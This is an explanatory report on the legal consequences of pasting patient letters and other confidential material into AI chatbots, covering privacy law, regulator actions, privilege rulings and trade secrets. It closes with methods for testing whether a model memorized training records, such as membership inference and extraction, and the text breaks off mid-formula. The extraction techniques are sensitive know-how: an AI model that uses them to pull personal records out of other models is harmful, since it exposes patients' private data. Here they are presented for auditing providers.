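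The transfer rules are much harder to satisfy for chatbots that send data to China, because the European Commission has made no adequacy decision for that country. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch privacy watchdog warns about uploading info to DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the Dutch regulator warned DeepSeek users that entering information about other people could break privacy law. The regulator also started a wider investigation into how apps send personal data to China.

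### Schools, federal agencies and California

Suppose the clinic belongs to a university and the patient is a student. HIPAA's definition of protected health information excludes student records covered by the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA). FERPA's regulations define disclosure as permitting access to, or communicating, identifiable information from education records "by any means" to anyone except the party that provided or created the record. Sending such information to a hosted model in a prompt is therefore a disclosure.

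Schools normally rely on an exception for school officials with a legitimate educational interest. An outside company can count as a school official if it performs a service for which the school would otherwise use its own employees, is under the school's "direct control" in how it uses and maintains the records, and follows the limits on passing them on. Summarising letters easily meets the first condition. Direct control is harder, and a school can show it only through a contract. A chatbot company that a doctor uses as an individual consumer is not under the school's direct control.

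Treatment records of adult students are exempt from FERPA's definition of education records only as long as nobody but the people providing the treatment can see them. If a student clinic sends one of these records to an AI company, which does not treat anyone, the record could lose the exemption and become an ordinary education record. This is a reading of the statute, not a settled rule for AI services.

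The Privacy Act of 1974 applies to federal agencies, so it would cover a veterans' hospital but not a private clinic. An agency may not disclose a record from its files "by any means of communication to any person, or to another agency" without the individual's written consent, unless an exception applies. One exception is for the agency's own staff who need the record for their duties, and it covers a model on the agency's own machines. To share records with contractors, agencies usually rely on the exception for routine uses, which requires them to publish the use in advance and show that it is compatible with their purpose in collecting the record. They must also record the date, purpose and recipient of each such disclosure. An official who knowingly and wilfully makes a forbidden disclosure commits a misdemeanour, with a fine of up to $5,000.

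California's consumer privacy law defines "sharing" personal information narrowly, as passing it to a third party for cross-context behavioural advertising, whether or not money changes hands. This kind of advertising targets people according to what they did on other companies' sites and services. Pasting a letter into a model to get a summary is not sharing in this sense, so a business can truthfully state that it "does not share" personal information even if it sends all of it to an AI company for tasks like this.

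Selling has a wider meaning in the same law and includes passing information to a third party for any "valuable consideration". If a chatbot company gives a business a free or cheaper service in return for the right to train on its prompts, one could argue that the business has sold the data. The business can avoid this by using the company as a service provider, under a written contract that limits the company to using the data for the business's purposes.

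The clinic's letters mostly fall outside this law, which exempts patient information covered by HIPAA or by California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act. The medical act prohibits disclosure without the patient's authorisation, with exceptions that include disclosures to companies providing medical data processing or administrative services. Morgan Lewis' *Healthcare AI Deployment* (2026) says that state privacy laws may apply where HIPAA does not, and advises keeping protected health information out of public AI tools.

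### The argument that no human read it

Doctors who paste letters about patients into chatbots may feel that they haven't disclosed anything, because a program turned the text into numbers and produced a summary, and no stranger learned the diagnosis. They are right if disclosure means letting another person know something.

This argument has some legal support. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court heard a case brought by people whose credit files wrongly linked them to a list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. Some of them argued that TransUnion had published the false information by sending it to the companies that printed its letters. The court was unpersuaded, and noted in a footnote that older cases on publication generally require evidence that someone "actually read and not merely processed" the document. In 2022 a federal appeals court applied similar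 reasoning to a debt collector that had sent a mailing company details of a debt, including that it arose from a child's medical treatment. It held that the father could not sue because he had suffered no concrete harm.

An even closer case arose under California's medical privacy act. In 2014 a state appeals court dismissed claims worth up to $4 billion against Sutter Health, after a thief took a computer holding the records of about four million patients. The patients had not alleged that anyone had looked at the records, and the court reasoned that confidentiality is not breached until an unauthorised person views them. Under HIPAA's breach rules, whether someone "actually acquired or viewed" the information is one of four factors an organisation weighs when it tries to show a low probability that an incident compromised the data.

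These authorities all concern whether patients can sue, or whether the holder must notify them, after something has gone wrong. The clinic has to decide earlier, before it sends the letter, whether it needs a contract. For that decision, the statutory definitions look to access. HIPAA refers to "provision of access to", the GDPR to "otherwise making available", and FERPA to permitting access. The GDPR's definition of processing also applies "whether or not by automated means", which makes it hard to argue that reading by a machine doesn't count. HHS's guidance on encrypted storage goes further, because it covers hosts that cannot read the records.

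The argument is strongest under the Privacy Act, which does not define disclosure and forbids communication "to any person". But the Office of Management and Budget, which guides agencies on the act, stated in 1975 that disclosure can mean either transferring a record or granting access to it.

A rule based on access also has practical advantages. Neither the clinic nor the patient can know whether anyone at the AI company read a particular letter. Reviewers open flagged conversations, so a letter that no human has read when the doctor submits it may be read a week later. If the duty to sign a contract depended on whether someone eventually read the letter, the clinic couldn't tell in advance whether it had that duty.

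Whether anyone could read the records does matter under HIPAA, but mostly for the consequences of an incident. HHS explains that if thieves take records encrypted to its standard but don't get the key, the host doesn't have to report the theft to its customer as a breach. The host and customer still need the agreement, even if the records are encrypted.

### How regulators treat staff who use public chatbots

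The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published a warning about chatbots at work on August 6, 2024, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The authority's *Caution* (2024) describes an employee of a general practice who entered patients' medical data into an AI chatbot against the employer's rules, and someone at a telecoms company who entered a file including customers' addresses. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch privacy watchdog warns firms that use AI chatbots* (2024) reports that the patient data ended up on the technology company's servers, and that the company could have used it for training.

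According to the Dutch regulator, staff who enter personal data in a prompt against their employer's rules cause a data breach, which the employer must in many cases report to the regulator and to the people affected. If the employer's policy allows the practice, the regulator doesn't consider it a breach but says it is often still unlawful.

A letter pasted into a chatbot reaches the same servers whether or not the employer allowed it, but the GDPR defines a breach as a failure of security that leads to, among other things, unauthorised disclosure. A clinic that tells its doctors to use a public chatbot has made a bad decision rather than suffered a security failure, and has to answer for having no legal basis or no processor contract. An employer with no policy falls between one that allows pasting and one that forbids it. Since the GDPR allows staff to process personal data only on the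 controller's instructions, a paste that nobody authorised is probably closer to a breach.

In Germany, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information had taken a similar position on the second situation. The commissioner's *Checklist for the use of LLM-based chatbots* (2023) advises against entering any personal data if the terms allow the provider to use it for its own purposes, because there will generally be no legal basis. The commissioner also warns that an organisation without internal rules must expect uncontrolled use by its staff, and may be liable for it.

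Deleting the patient's name doesn't solve the problem for a European clinic. In the Hamburg checklist's example, a request to draft a mediocre job reference for a salesman at a particular car dealership could identify him if someone can tell which company sent it and when. A letter about a rare operation at a small clinic could identify the patient in the same way. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who can't link them to anyone. But it also held that the duty to tell people about recipients depends on the sender's position when it collects the data. The clinic can always link its own letters to its patients, so it can't leave the AI company off its list of recipients just because the company can't identify them.

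Later cases suggest the problem has grown since 2024. In the autumn of 2025, staff at the Dutch municipality of Eindhoven uploaded personal data to public AI websites, including documents from youth care. *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?* (Illingworth, 2026) summarises the Dutch press reports. The council found the uploads by checking a sample of its outgoing traffic, reported them to the regulator on October 23 and banned public AI sites the same day. It couldn't establish how much its staff had uploaded in total, though according to a later report they uploaded more than 1,000 documents in one month. The council asked OpenAI to delete the files, but by June 2026 OpenAI had not confirmed doing so.

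The Danish regulator received at least 77 breach reports about AI services between the start of 2024 and October 2026, 49 of them in 2026, according to B.T.'s *Tilsyn ser flere sager om deling af personoplysninger med AI* (2026). The broadcaster TV 2 obtained the figures through an access request. The breaches involved names, national identity numbers and health information. In one, a worker at an after-school club had given ChatGPT photographs of the children to make funny football pictures for the World Cup. The total is small for a whole country, but it includes only breaches that organisations noticed and reported, and some of the rise may be due to better detection.

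The Danish regulator, Datatilsynet, changed its emphasis because most of these organisations already had written rules. Its *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026), published on December 1, concludes that guidelines and awareness campaigns are often not enough. The regulator will now look for technical measures at organisations that handle a lot of personal data, and for checks that the measures work, such as logging staff use of AI and inspecting samples.

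The regulator had tested this approach on the municipality of Kerteminde, which it began investigating in June 2026 after press coverage. Kerteminde had limited general access on its computers to one AI tool, banned the use of personal data in it, and considered the risk that staff would break the ban. The regulator reminded the municipality that instructions alone are generally not enough, and closed the case without further action. It took no position on the rest of the municipality's risk assessment, so the outcome isn't a general approval of such arrangements.

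In all these European cases the regulator focused on the employer. In the United States, Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026) reports that the director of HHS's civil rights office wants organisations to apply HIPAA's Security Rule to AI as they would to any other technology. The office said the main risks include exposing health information without a business associate agreement.

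### Working out the answer for the clinic

The clinic can settle most cases by asking five questions before anyone pastes a letter:

1. Does the letter leave computers that the clinic itself controls? If it doesn't, there is no disclosure, and only the rules on internal use apply.
2. Could anyone still identify the patient from the text that leaves? HIPAA stops applying to properly de-identified text. Under the GDPR the clinic should assume that the text is still personal data in its own hands.
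3. Has the recipient signed a contract that limits it to the clinic's purposes? Under HIPAA this is a business associate agreement, and under the GDPR an Article 28 contract. If there is none, the clinic should not send the letter.
4. Does the contract cover the particular feature, and every other company that the letter will reach? Web search and outside tools often fall outside it.
5. Does the letter, or access to it, cross a border that matters? For a European clinic this means leaving the European Economic Area.

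The table gives the results for one pasted letter. It assumes that the letter still identifies the patient.

| Where the model runs | HIPAA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic's own computers | Use | Processing by the controller, with no outside recipient |
| Computers rented from a cloud company | Disclosure to a business associate, even if the host has no key; lawful with an agreement | Disclosure to a processor; lawful with an Article 28 contract |
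| A provider's servers, under a business contract | Disclosure; lawful if the agreement covers the feature | Disclosure to a recipient who is not a third party, unless the provider uses the letter for its own purposes; transfer rules may apply |
| A public chatbot, through a personal account | Disclosure without an agreement, and presumably a breach | Disclosure to a third party; a breach if it was against the clinic's rules, and usually unlawful even if it wasn't |
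| A partner hospital that holds a copy of the weights | Use if the clinic runs its own copy; disclosure if it sends the letter to the partner's | The same distinction; the partner may be a processor or a controller |

HIPAA does not require a business associate agreement when the clinic sends the letter to the partner for the patient's treatment, but it does when the partner is only running the summarising service for the clinic.

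If a doctor has already entered patient information into a personal AI account, the GDPR gives the clinic 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and requires it to tell the patient if the risk is high. Under HIPAA, the clinic must tell the patient within 60 days of discovering the breach, unless its risk assessment shows a low probability that the incident compromised the information. For that assessment, the clinic needs to know which account the doctor used, whether the provider could train on the chat, and whether the doctor has deleted it.

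## Whether a prompt gives up privilege or secrecy

A contract with the AI company can make it lawful for a clinic to send the company a letter, but it doesn't settle whether someone else can later demand to see what the clinic typed. Suppose a patient believes the clinic discharged them too early and threatens to sue. The clinic's manager pastes the discharge letter into a chatbot, adds the advice of the clinic's lawyer, and asks how strong the claim looks. The patient's lawyer then asks to see the chat.

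### Two protections and how a client loses them

In the United States, attorney-client privilege lets a client refuse to reveal confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice. The work product doctrine protects material prepared for a current or expected lawsuit, such as notes on strategy. Waiver means losing a protection through one's own act. A client usually waives the privilege by showing the communication to any outsider, because the privilege covers only what the client keeps confidential. Work product protection exists to stop one side from exploiting the other's preparation, so a party usually waives it only by giving the material to the opponent or making it likely that the opponent will get it. In *Protecting Privilege in the Age of AI*, the tax lawyer Hernandez (2026) concludes that disclosure to an AI company can waive the privilege without waiving work product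 protection.

Neither protection covers the discharge letter, because it existed before the dispute and the clinic can't make it privileged by sending it to a lawyer. Most US states also have a doctor-patient privilege, but that belongs to the patient, and a doctor generally can't waive it by pasting the letter somewhere. The clinic could lose protection for the lawyer's advice, the manager's questions and the chatbot's answers.

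### Heppner and his 31 documents

In *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal case in the federal court in Manhattan, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) gave what appears to be the first US ruling on whether chats with a public AI tool about a criminal investigation are protected. Prosecutors had charged Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he received a grand jury subpoena and learned that he was a target, Heppner used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to write reports on his defence strategy and the arguments he might make. His lawyers had not told him to do this, but some of what he typed came from them, and he later gave them the reports.

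When FBI agents searched his home in November 2025, they seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers claimed both protections, and the prosecutors agreed not to read the documents until the judge decided. Rakoff ruled for the prosecutors from the bench on February 10, 2026, and published his reasons a week later.

Rakoff found that the documents failed at least two of the three requirements for attorney-client privilege. They were not communications with a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the claim. In response to the argument that typing into Claude is like using a cloud-based word processor, he said that using a word processor doesn't make a document privileged either. He added that every recognised privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship", which for attorney-client privilege means one with a professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline.

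Rakoff also found that the documents were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy meant Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality. Under the policy, the company collected users' inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training, and could pass data to third parties, including regulators. The policy also allowed disclosure in connection with disputes and litigation, even without a subpoena. Rakoff did not discuss whether Heppner could have opted out of training, or had done so.

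Rakoff thought the third requirement, that the client was seeking legal advice, was a closer call, since Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude to talk to them. But because they had not directed him to use it, Rakoff asked only whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude itself. When prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it replied that it was not a lawyer and could not give formal legal advice. Giving the reports to Heppner's lawyers afterwards could not make them privileged.

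Heppner's lawyers had suggested that the documents contained information they had given him in confidence. Rakoff answered in a footnote that even if this information had been privileged, Heppner waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, as he would have by telling anyone else. On that reasoning, if the clinic's manager pastes in the lawyer's advice, the chat is unprotected and the advice may lose its protection too.

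The work product claim failed because Heppner had acted alone, and the Second Circuit precedents that Rakoff applied cover only material prepared by a lawyer or at a lawyer's request. His lawyers also conceded that the reports did not reflect their strategy when he wrote them, though the reports later affected it. Rakoff therefore never decided whether typing something into a chatbot waives work product protection. Several summaries describe the case as if he had, including Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026).

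### What Heppner leaves open

Rakoff suggested that the outcome might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, because the chatbot "might arguably" then have worked like a skilled professional acting as the lawyer's agent. He was referring to *United States v. Kovel* (1961), in which an appeals court extended the privilege to an accountant working for a law firm and compared the accountant to an interpreter who helps the lawyer understand a client's affairs. Hernandez lists the conditions for this protection: the lawyer engages the helper, the work helps the lawyer give advice, and the communication stays confidential.

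The law firm HSF Kramer considers enterprise accounts another open question, because their contracts often keep customers' data separate and bar training on it. But many of these contracts still let the provider disclose information in response to legal requests, and confidentiality was only one of Rakoff's grounds. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that his reasoning extends to some enterprise services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions.

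A business contract with strict confidentiality terms should help the clinic keep the privilege in legal advice it already has, because the company receiving the text must keep it secret. The contract does little to make the manager's new conversation with the chatbot privileged, because that isn't a conversation with a lawyer. For the new conversation to be privileged, the clinic's lawyer needs to have asked for the work. The later rulings did not decide a case with both a confidentiality contract and a lawyer's request, so a clinic that has both is in a good position but can't be certain the privilege will hold.

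### Parties to civil lawsuits have kept their notes

On the day Rakoff ruled from the bench, Michigan magistrate judge Anthony Patti refused to order Sohyon Warner to hand over her AI materials in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* (2026). Warner was suing her former employer without a lawyer and had used ChatGPT. The company wanted everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit.

Patti found that the request came too late and the material was at most marginally relevant. He also held that the work product doctrine would protect the material anyway. The federal rule for civil cases covers what a party or its representative prepares for litigation, so a person without a lawyer can rely on it. Using ChatGPT had not waived the protection, because waiver requires disclosure to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one. He wrote that chatbots are "tools, not persons, even if they may have administrators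 somewhere in the background".

That phrase has become the standard quotation for the tool view, but it was only an additional reason for refusing a late request. Patti did not examine OpenAI's terms, and he upheld only the work product objection, not attorney-client privilege.

In March a federal court in Colorado followed him in *Morgan v. V2X*, another employment case brought by someone without a lawyer. The court reasoned that using a chatbot technically discloses information to a third party, but that an adversary is highly unlikely to get it without some legal process (Langan, Herrera and Nugent 2026, *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*). The plaintiff still had to name the tool he had used. According to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026), he had not shown how the name would reveal his strategy, and his opponent had a legitimate reason to check whether its confidential documents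 were safe.

Two state courts took the same side in June. In *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, a Texas business dispute, a company withheld ChatGPT conversations. According to Schwegmann and Barnes (2026) in *What the Feds Took, Texas May Protect*, Kris Tate had worked through the dispute in those conversations. Judge Grant Dorfman read them privately and ruled in a brief entry on June 3 that a non-lawyer's chats can be work product and that sharing the information with ChatGPT had not waived the protection. Texas's work-product rule expressly covers material prepared "by or for a party". Dorfman did make the company hand over some pages that were not work product and disclose every document from the other side that it had shared with ChatGPT.

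A day later a New York judge, Rhonda Fischer, decided *Assini v. Hayward*. The plaintiffs had subpoenaed OpenAI directly for everything their opponent had used to draft his filings. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT*, report that Fischer cancelled the subpoena. She held that people can reasonably expect "some privacy and confidentiality" when they use these tools, and compared AI services to cloud storage.

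Lee and colleagues call *Heppner* the lone outlier, and think the rulings reflect different circumstances more than a true split. That is mostly right for work product, because Rakoff applied a narrower test in a criminal case, but it is less reassuring for privilege. Neither *Warner* nor *Morgan* held that a client can type a lawyer's advice into a public chatbot and keep the privilege, and *Assini* involved a man with no lawyer. Hernandez's August 2026 advice to tax professionals still discussed the same two federal rulings, *Heppner* and *Warner*. The clinic manager's own analysis would probably be protected from a request in a civil lawsuit if the manager wrote it because of the threatened claim. A question about the lawyer's advice on an ordinary supply contract would not have that protection, because nobody was preparing for litigation.

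Calling an expert witness can also end the protection for prompts. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports a federal judge's ruling that the prompts an expert's team used to choose which documents the expert would read were part of the basis for the expert's opinions. The other side was entitled to see them, but nobody had kept a complete record.

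### Other people's documents

Litigants often hold their opponents' confidential papers under a court's protective order, which sets out what each side may do with them. *Airbnb v. Tillman*, decided in Kansas on December 2, 2026, concerned such an order (Robinson 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). The order required Alan Tillman, who was defending a trademark case without a lawyer, to certify certain safeguards in writing before he submitted Airbnb's confidential material to an AI tool, including that he could delete the material from the tool afterwards.

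Tillman kept the files on his own hard drive and gave Codex, an OpenAI agent connected to his ChatGPT account, access to the folder. He argued that he had uploaded nothing, but conceded that Codex had reviewed an expert's report. Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland held that giving the program access to the files counted as submitting them. She barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and made him pay some of Airbnb's legal costs, but refused to ban him from using AI in the rest of the case. Tillman may still object to the district judge.

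Her ruling interprets one word in one order, but it fits how agents work, since the provider of a hosted model receives any file the agent opens. A clinic that gives an agent access to the folder holding its 10,000 letters should assume it has made all of them available, even if the agent opens only three.

Tillman also admitted that he could not certify what happened in the provider's own retention and backup systems. The defendants in another Kansas case, *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, went further, arguing that getting data back from a tool that trains on it is "practically impossible", as quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Access to Open AI Tools* (2026). That argument works well only against tools that train on users' data, and courts have started to make the same distinction. The law firm Akin's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* describes one court that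 restricted public AI tools for confidential documents and another that banned them for everything the parties exchanged, requiring closed enterprise systems instead. The first approach matches *Morgan*, where the amended order allows confidential material only in tools whose provider has promised by contract not to train on it or disclose it.

### Outsider or tool

Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who runs a company that builds AI for courts, made the fullest case for the tool view in an April 2026 article, which Langan and colleagues summarise and respond to. McCormack and Klapper argue that telling an outsider ends the privilege because a person who hears a secret can repeat it, testify about it or be ordered to produce it. A program can't choose to reveal a secret or testify. They say courts should therefore ask whether the information was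 already privileged and, if so, whether using the tool created one of those risks. On this view, Rakoff was wrong to treat software as somebody Heppner had talked to.

The natural reply is that Heppner also told Anthropic, which can do most of the things on that list. Its staff can read flagged conversations, and its lawyers can receive a subpoena. The order that made OpenAI preserve users' deleted chats shows that this is a practical risk. Langan and colleagues focus on training. They cite experiments in which researchers got models, including Claude, to reproduce parts of their training data, and argue that distinctive text typed by one user could in theory appear in an answer to another. They accept that the risk may be very small, but don't accept that it is zero.

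Much of this reply would also apply to email and online storage. A cloud company can receive a subpoena too, but courts have not held that a law firm waives privilege by keeping its files with one. The comparison fails for training, because a storage company doesn't normally build its customers' documents into a product that answers other customers' questions. If the contract forbids training and limits staff access, an AI provider differs little from the company that hosts the clinic's email.

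Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, take a position between the two. They think Rakoff reached the right result but should have stopped after finding that Claude was not a lawyer and that no lawyer had asked Heppner to use it. If Heppner had typed "securities fraud defense strategies" into Google and given his lawyer the printout, the printout would not have been privileged, and neither would a conversation with a well-informed friend. Calling the chatbot a tool would therefore not have made his exchanges with it privileged.

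They object to the part of the ruling that makes confidentiality depend on a company's privacy policy. Google and Microsoft have similar terms, so the reasoning could apply to any document a client writes in an online word processor. They cite a New Jersey case in which an employee kept the privilege in personal emails opened on a work computer, despite the employer's monitoring policy. They also cite a 2024 federal appeals ruling that Google's terms did not end a user's expectation of privacy against the government. The second case concerned police searches, so it supports their argument only by analogy.

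Curl and Kshirsagar's most persuasive example is translation. A client who doesn't speak English can pay a human interpreter $50 to $150 an hour and keep the privilege. Under Rakoff's reasoning, a client who uses an AI translator to write to the same lawyer could lose it because of the tool's terms, which few people read and nobody can negotiate. They propose that courts instead ask whether the client prepared the material for a lawyer, whether it reveals privileged communications, and whether the client took reasonable steps to keep it confidential.

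For individuals, this seems a better test than Rakoff's, but the clinic would still have to read the provider's terms as one of the reasonable steps. An organisation can choose its provider and often negotiate the contract, so a court would reasonably expect it to know whether the provider trains on its prompts. Curl and Kshirsagar also leave open whether a model's memorizing a document during training would itself count as disclosure for privilege purposes.

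### Public and closed tools in Britain

English law has one privilege for communications between lawyer and client, and another that also covers communications with third parties made for the dominant purpose of litigation. Both depend on confidentiality. British judges have distinguished public chatbots from closed tools, which keep what a customer types away from other users and the public.

Under the 2025 official guidance, judges in England and Wales should treat anything they type into a public chatbot as "published to all the world". The Upper Tribunal that hears immigration appeals later applied this idea to lawyers, stating that putting client letters into a tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain, breaches confidentiality and waives privilege. It said closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot can do tasks like summarising without those risks.

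This is the clearest British statement, and it goes further than Rakoff did. But the tribunal was dealing with lawyers' misconduct, including citations of cases that did not exist, and did not need to settle the law of privilege. The statement also misdescribes the technology in most cases, because a letter in a provider's log is not on the internet, where the public could look it up. Other English authority points to a narrower rule. In *Gotha City v Sotheby's* (1998), the Court of Appeal accepted that a client can show a privileged document to an outsider in confidence and still keep it from everyone else. If that applies to AI companies, privilege would depend on whether the provider has to keep the text confidential, which is a difficult question for consumer accounts.

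A product's name isn't enough to answer that question, because Microsoft, for example, sells Copilot in consumer and business versions with different terms. "Open" here also doesn't mean open-weight, since running an open-weight model on the clinic's own computers discloses nothing to outsiders.

A British clinic also owes its patients a duty of confidence, whether or not it keeps legal privilege. Removing the patient's identity can matter more for this duty than under data protection law. In *Source Informatics*, the Court of Appeal held that pharmacists did not breach patients' confidence by supplying anonymised prescription data to a company that sold it on. If the patient can't be identified from the pasted text, a claim for breach of confidence would be weak.

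### Trade secrets

The clinic may also have information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, such as the prices it has negotiated with insurers or a method of predicting which patients will return. A single discharge letter will rarely be a trade secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects such information only if the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, and the EU's 2016 directive and the British regulations based on it have a similar condition. Security doesn't have to be perfect, so the clinic can share the information with a supplier without losing protection if the supplier has to keep it secret.

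Disclosure without that obligation is far riskier. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court explained that someone who reveals a trade secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the property right in it. If the clinic's finance director pastes the price list into a personal chatbot account whose terms allow training, the director has probably given it to a company that never promised the clinic to keep it secret. The clinic could respond that the list is still secret in fact because no competitor has seen it. That response has some force, because whether the information is generally known also matters under the statute. But the clinic would then have to argue about what the provider did with the list, which it can't easily find out.

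The clinic can more easily show that it took reasonable measures if the director broke a rule the clinic enforced. A written ban may not count for much if nobody checks whether staff follow it. Courts look at the owner's precautions as a whole, so one employee's mistake doesn't necessarily make them unreasonable. Samsung restricted staff use of generative AI in 2023 after engineers pasted source code into ChatGPT. A company that learned of such an incident and did nothing would find it much harder to show reasonable measures the next time.

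If the provider trains on the price list and the model later gives the figures to a competitor, the clinic may have no useful claim against anyone. The competitor asked an ordinary question and may not know where the answer came from. The clinic would also have to prove that the figures came from its list rather than a lucky guess.

Some of the secrets in the clinic's files belong to others. If the clinic holds a drug company's trial protocol under a confidentiality agreement, pasting the protocol into a chatbot can breach the agreement even if the protocol remains secret. Many such agreements predate these tools and allow disclosure only to employees and named advisers. An AI provider is neither, so under those agreements the clinic needs the drug company's permission first, even for a closed tool.

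## How to test whether a model has kept a record

A clinic that suspects a provider of training on its price list, or on a letter that a doctor pasted into a chatbot, may have only the model to examine. Nobody can search the weights for a patient's name, but anyone who can send requests to the model can measure how it responds to text from the record. Researchers have developed three main kinds of test for this.

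In membership inference, the tester has the whole record and checks whether the model predicts it suspiciously well. In a completion test, the tester supplies only the opening words and checks whether the model produces the rest. In the strongest test, the tester supplies nothing from the record and checks whether the model still outputs parts of it.

The method also depends on the tester's access to the model. Someone with the weights can calculate the exact probability that the model gives to any text. A customer of a hosted service often sees only the model's answers, so they have to ask many times and count how often the record appears.

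### Membership inference

Training reduces the loss on the training text, so an unusually low loss on a letter suggests that it was in the training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) developed a test of this kind for simpler models that sort records into categories. They trained a second model to distinguish the first model's predictions on its training records from its predictions on other records. They tried the test on models built with commercial services from companies such as Google and Amazon, and one of their datasets came from hospital discharges.

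Correctly finding that a record was in the training data can do harm by itself. Suppose the clinic trained a model only on letters about its HIV patients. Anyone who learns that a letter about a colleague was in the training data also learns that the colleague has HIV.

But a low loss may only mean that the text is easy to predict, like the stock phrases in a discharge letter. Stronger versions of the test account for this by training many reference models similar to the one under investigation, some with the record and some without it, and checking which group the real model resembles more closely.

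Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models, with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, to study how well a test can tell whether a document was in a model's training data. They scored the test by the chance that it ranks a random training document above a random document from outside the training data, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. For models trained in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of text suited to the model's size, the test always scored below 0.7, and it scored 0.553 on the largest model. When the researchers trained one small model with two passes over half as much text, the test's score rose from 0.620 to 0.744, so a model fine-tuned over several passes is probably easier to test.

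An outsider would struggle to do this well against a commercial model, because the researchers used 128 reference models for each test. Tests that need less computing leave out the reference models. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026), Luo, Chen and colleagues ran eight membership tests on passages in 25 languages that contained email addresses, and the results were close to guessing.

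Hayes and colleagues also found no link between how well membership inference worked on a document and how easily the model reproduced the document. The clinic therefore can't use membership inference as a substitute for an extraction test.

### Why membership inference cannot prove that a provider used a record

To accuse a provider, the clinic has to show that its test rarely gives a positive result for a model that wasn't trained on the letter. That false-positive rate depends on how the same model would have behaved if the developer had trained it on everything except the letter. Outsiders don't know what else was in the training data, and retraining a large model to settle one dispute would cost far too much. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that nobody can put a limit on the false-positive rate for a large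 commercial model, so the test can't give reliable evidence of what the developer trained it on.

Comparing the disputed letter with letters written after the model's training ended is a common but unreliable test. The model can't have seen the newer letters, but they mention newer drugs and different staff, so it may predict them less well even if it never trained on the disputed one.

Comparing the letter with altered versions of itself is no better. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list, and that a developer then removed every excerpt of her books from its training data. The model would still predict "Harry Potter" better than another name on the list, such as "Leo Osborne", because the web is full of reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter. The test would therefore wrongly indicate that the developer had trained the model on the books.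 It could give the same kind of false result for a patient whose accident was in the news.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often mistake a record that closely resembles a training record for the training record itself. They argue that the tests can identify a group of similar records that the model has memorized, but not which member of the group was in the training data. Discharge letters often resemble each other, since two patients who have the same operation under the same surgeon may get almost identical letters.

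Random strings are an exception. Suppose a record contains a nine-digit number that the clinic drew at random from a billion possibilities. The tester ranks all billion numbers by how likely the model rates each one. If the model was never given the real number, that number's rank is random, and the chance that it lands in the top k is at most k in a billion. So if the tester accuses a model only when the real number ranks in the top ten, the chance of accusing a model that was never given it is at most one in 100 million.

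The clinic's ordinary patient numbers work this way only if it issued them at random, because numbers issued in sequence are partly predictable. A positive result also wouldn't show how the number reached the training data. The provider may have trained on a doctor's chat, or someone else may have put a copy of the letter online.

### Completing a record from its opening words

The standard completion test takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. The software always picks the most likely next token (greedy decoding), so the same prompt always gives the same answer. Developers often report the results when they release a model.

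Most of what researchers first learned about memorization came from tests like this. According to Xiong and colleagues, Nicholas Carlini and others found in 2022 that larger models memorize more, that models are much more likely to reproduce text repeated in their training data, and that they reproduce more when given a longer opening. The chance of an exact match rose by orders of magnitude as the sequences grew from 50 to 950 tokens. In the same year, Katherine Lee and colleagues found that models trained on data full of duplicates produced ten times as much memorized text as models trained on data with the duplicates removed. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that models seldom memorize text that appears rarely in their training data.

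Greedy decoding can miss a record that the model would produce quite often in ordinary use. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage from the training data of Pythia 12B, an open model. The greedy answer matched the passage for 36 tokens, then diverged because the next real token was only the model's second choice. The standard test counts this as a failure to reproduce the passage. But chatbots normally choose at random among the likely tokens, and with that method the model would produce the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

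### How many tries it takes

Hayes and colleagues therefore proposed probabilistic extraction, which measures how likely the model is to produce the target text on each try. This probability, q, is the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to each token of the target, given the correct tokens before it. Someone with the weights can calculate q by running the text through the model once.

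The chance of missing the target on one try is 1 − q, and the chance of missing it n times in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. To succeed at least once with probability p, the person asking needs

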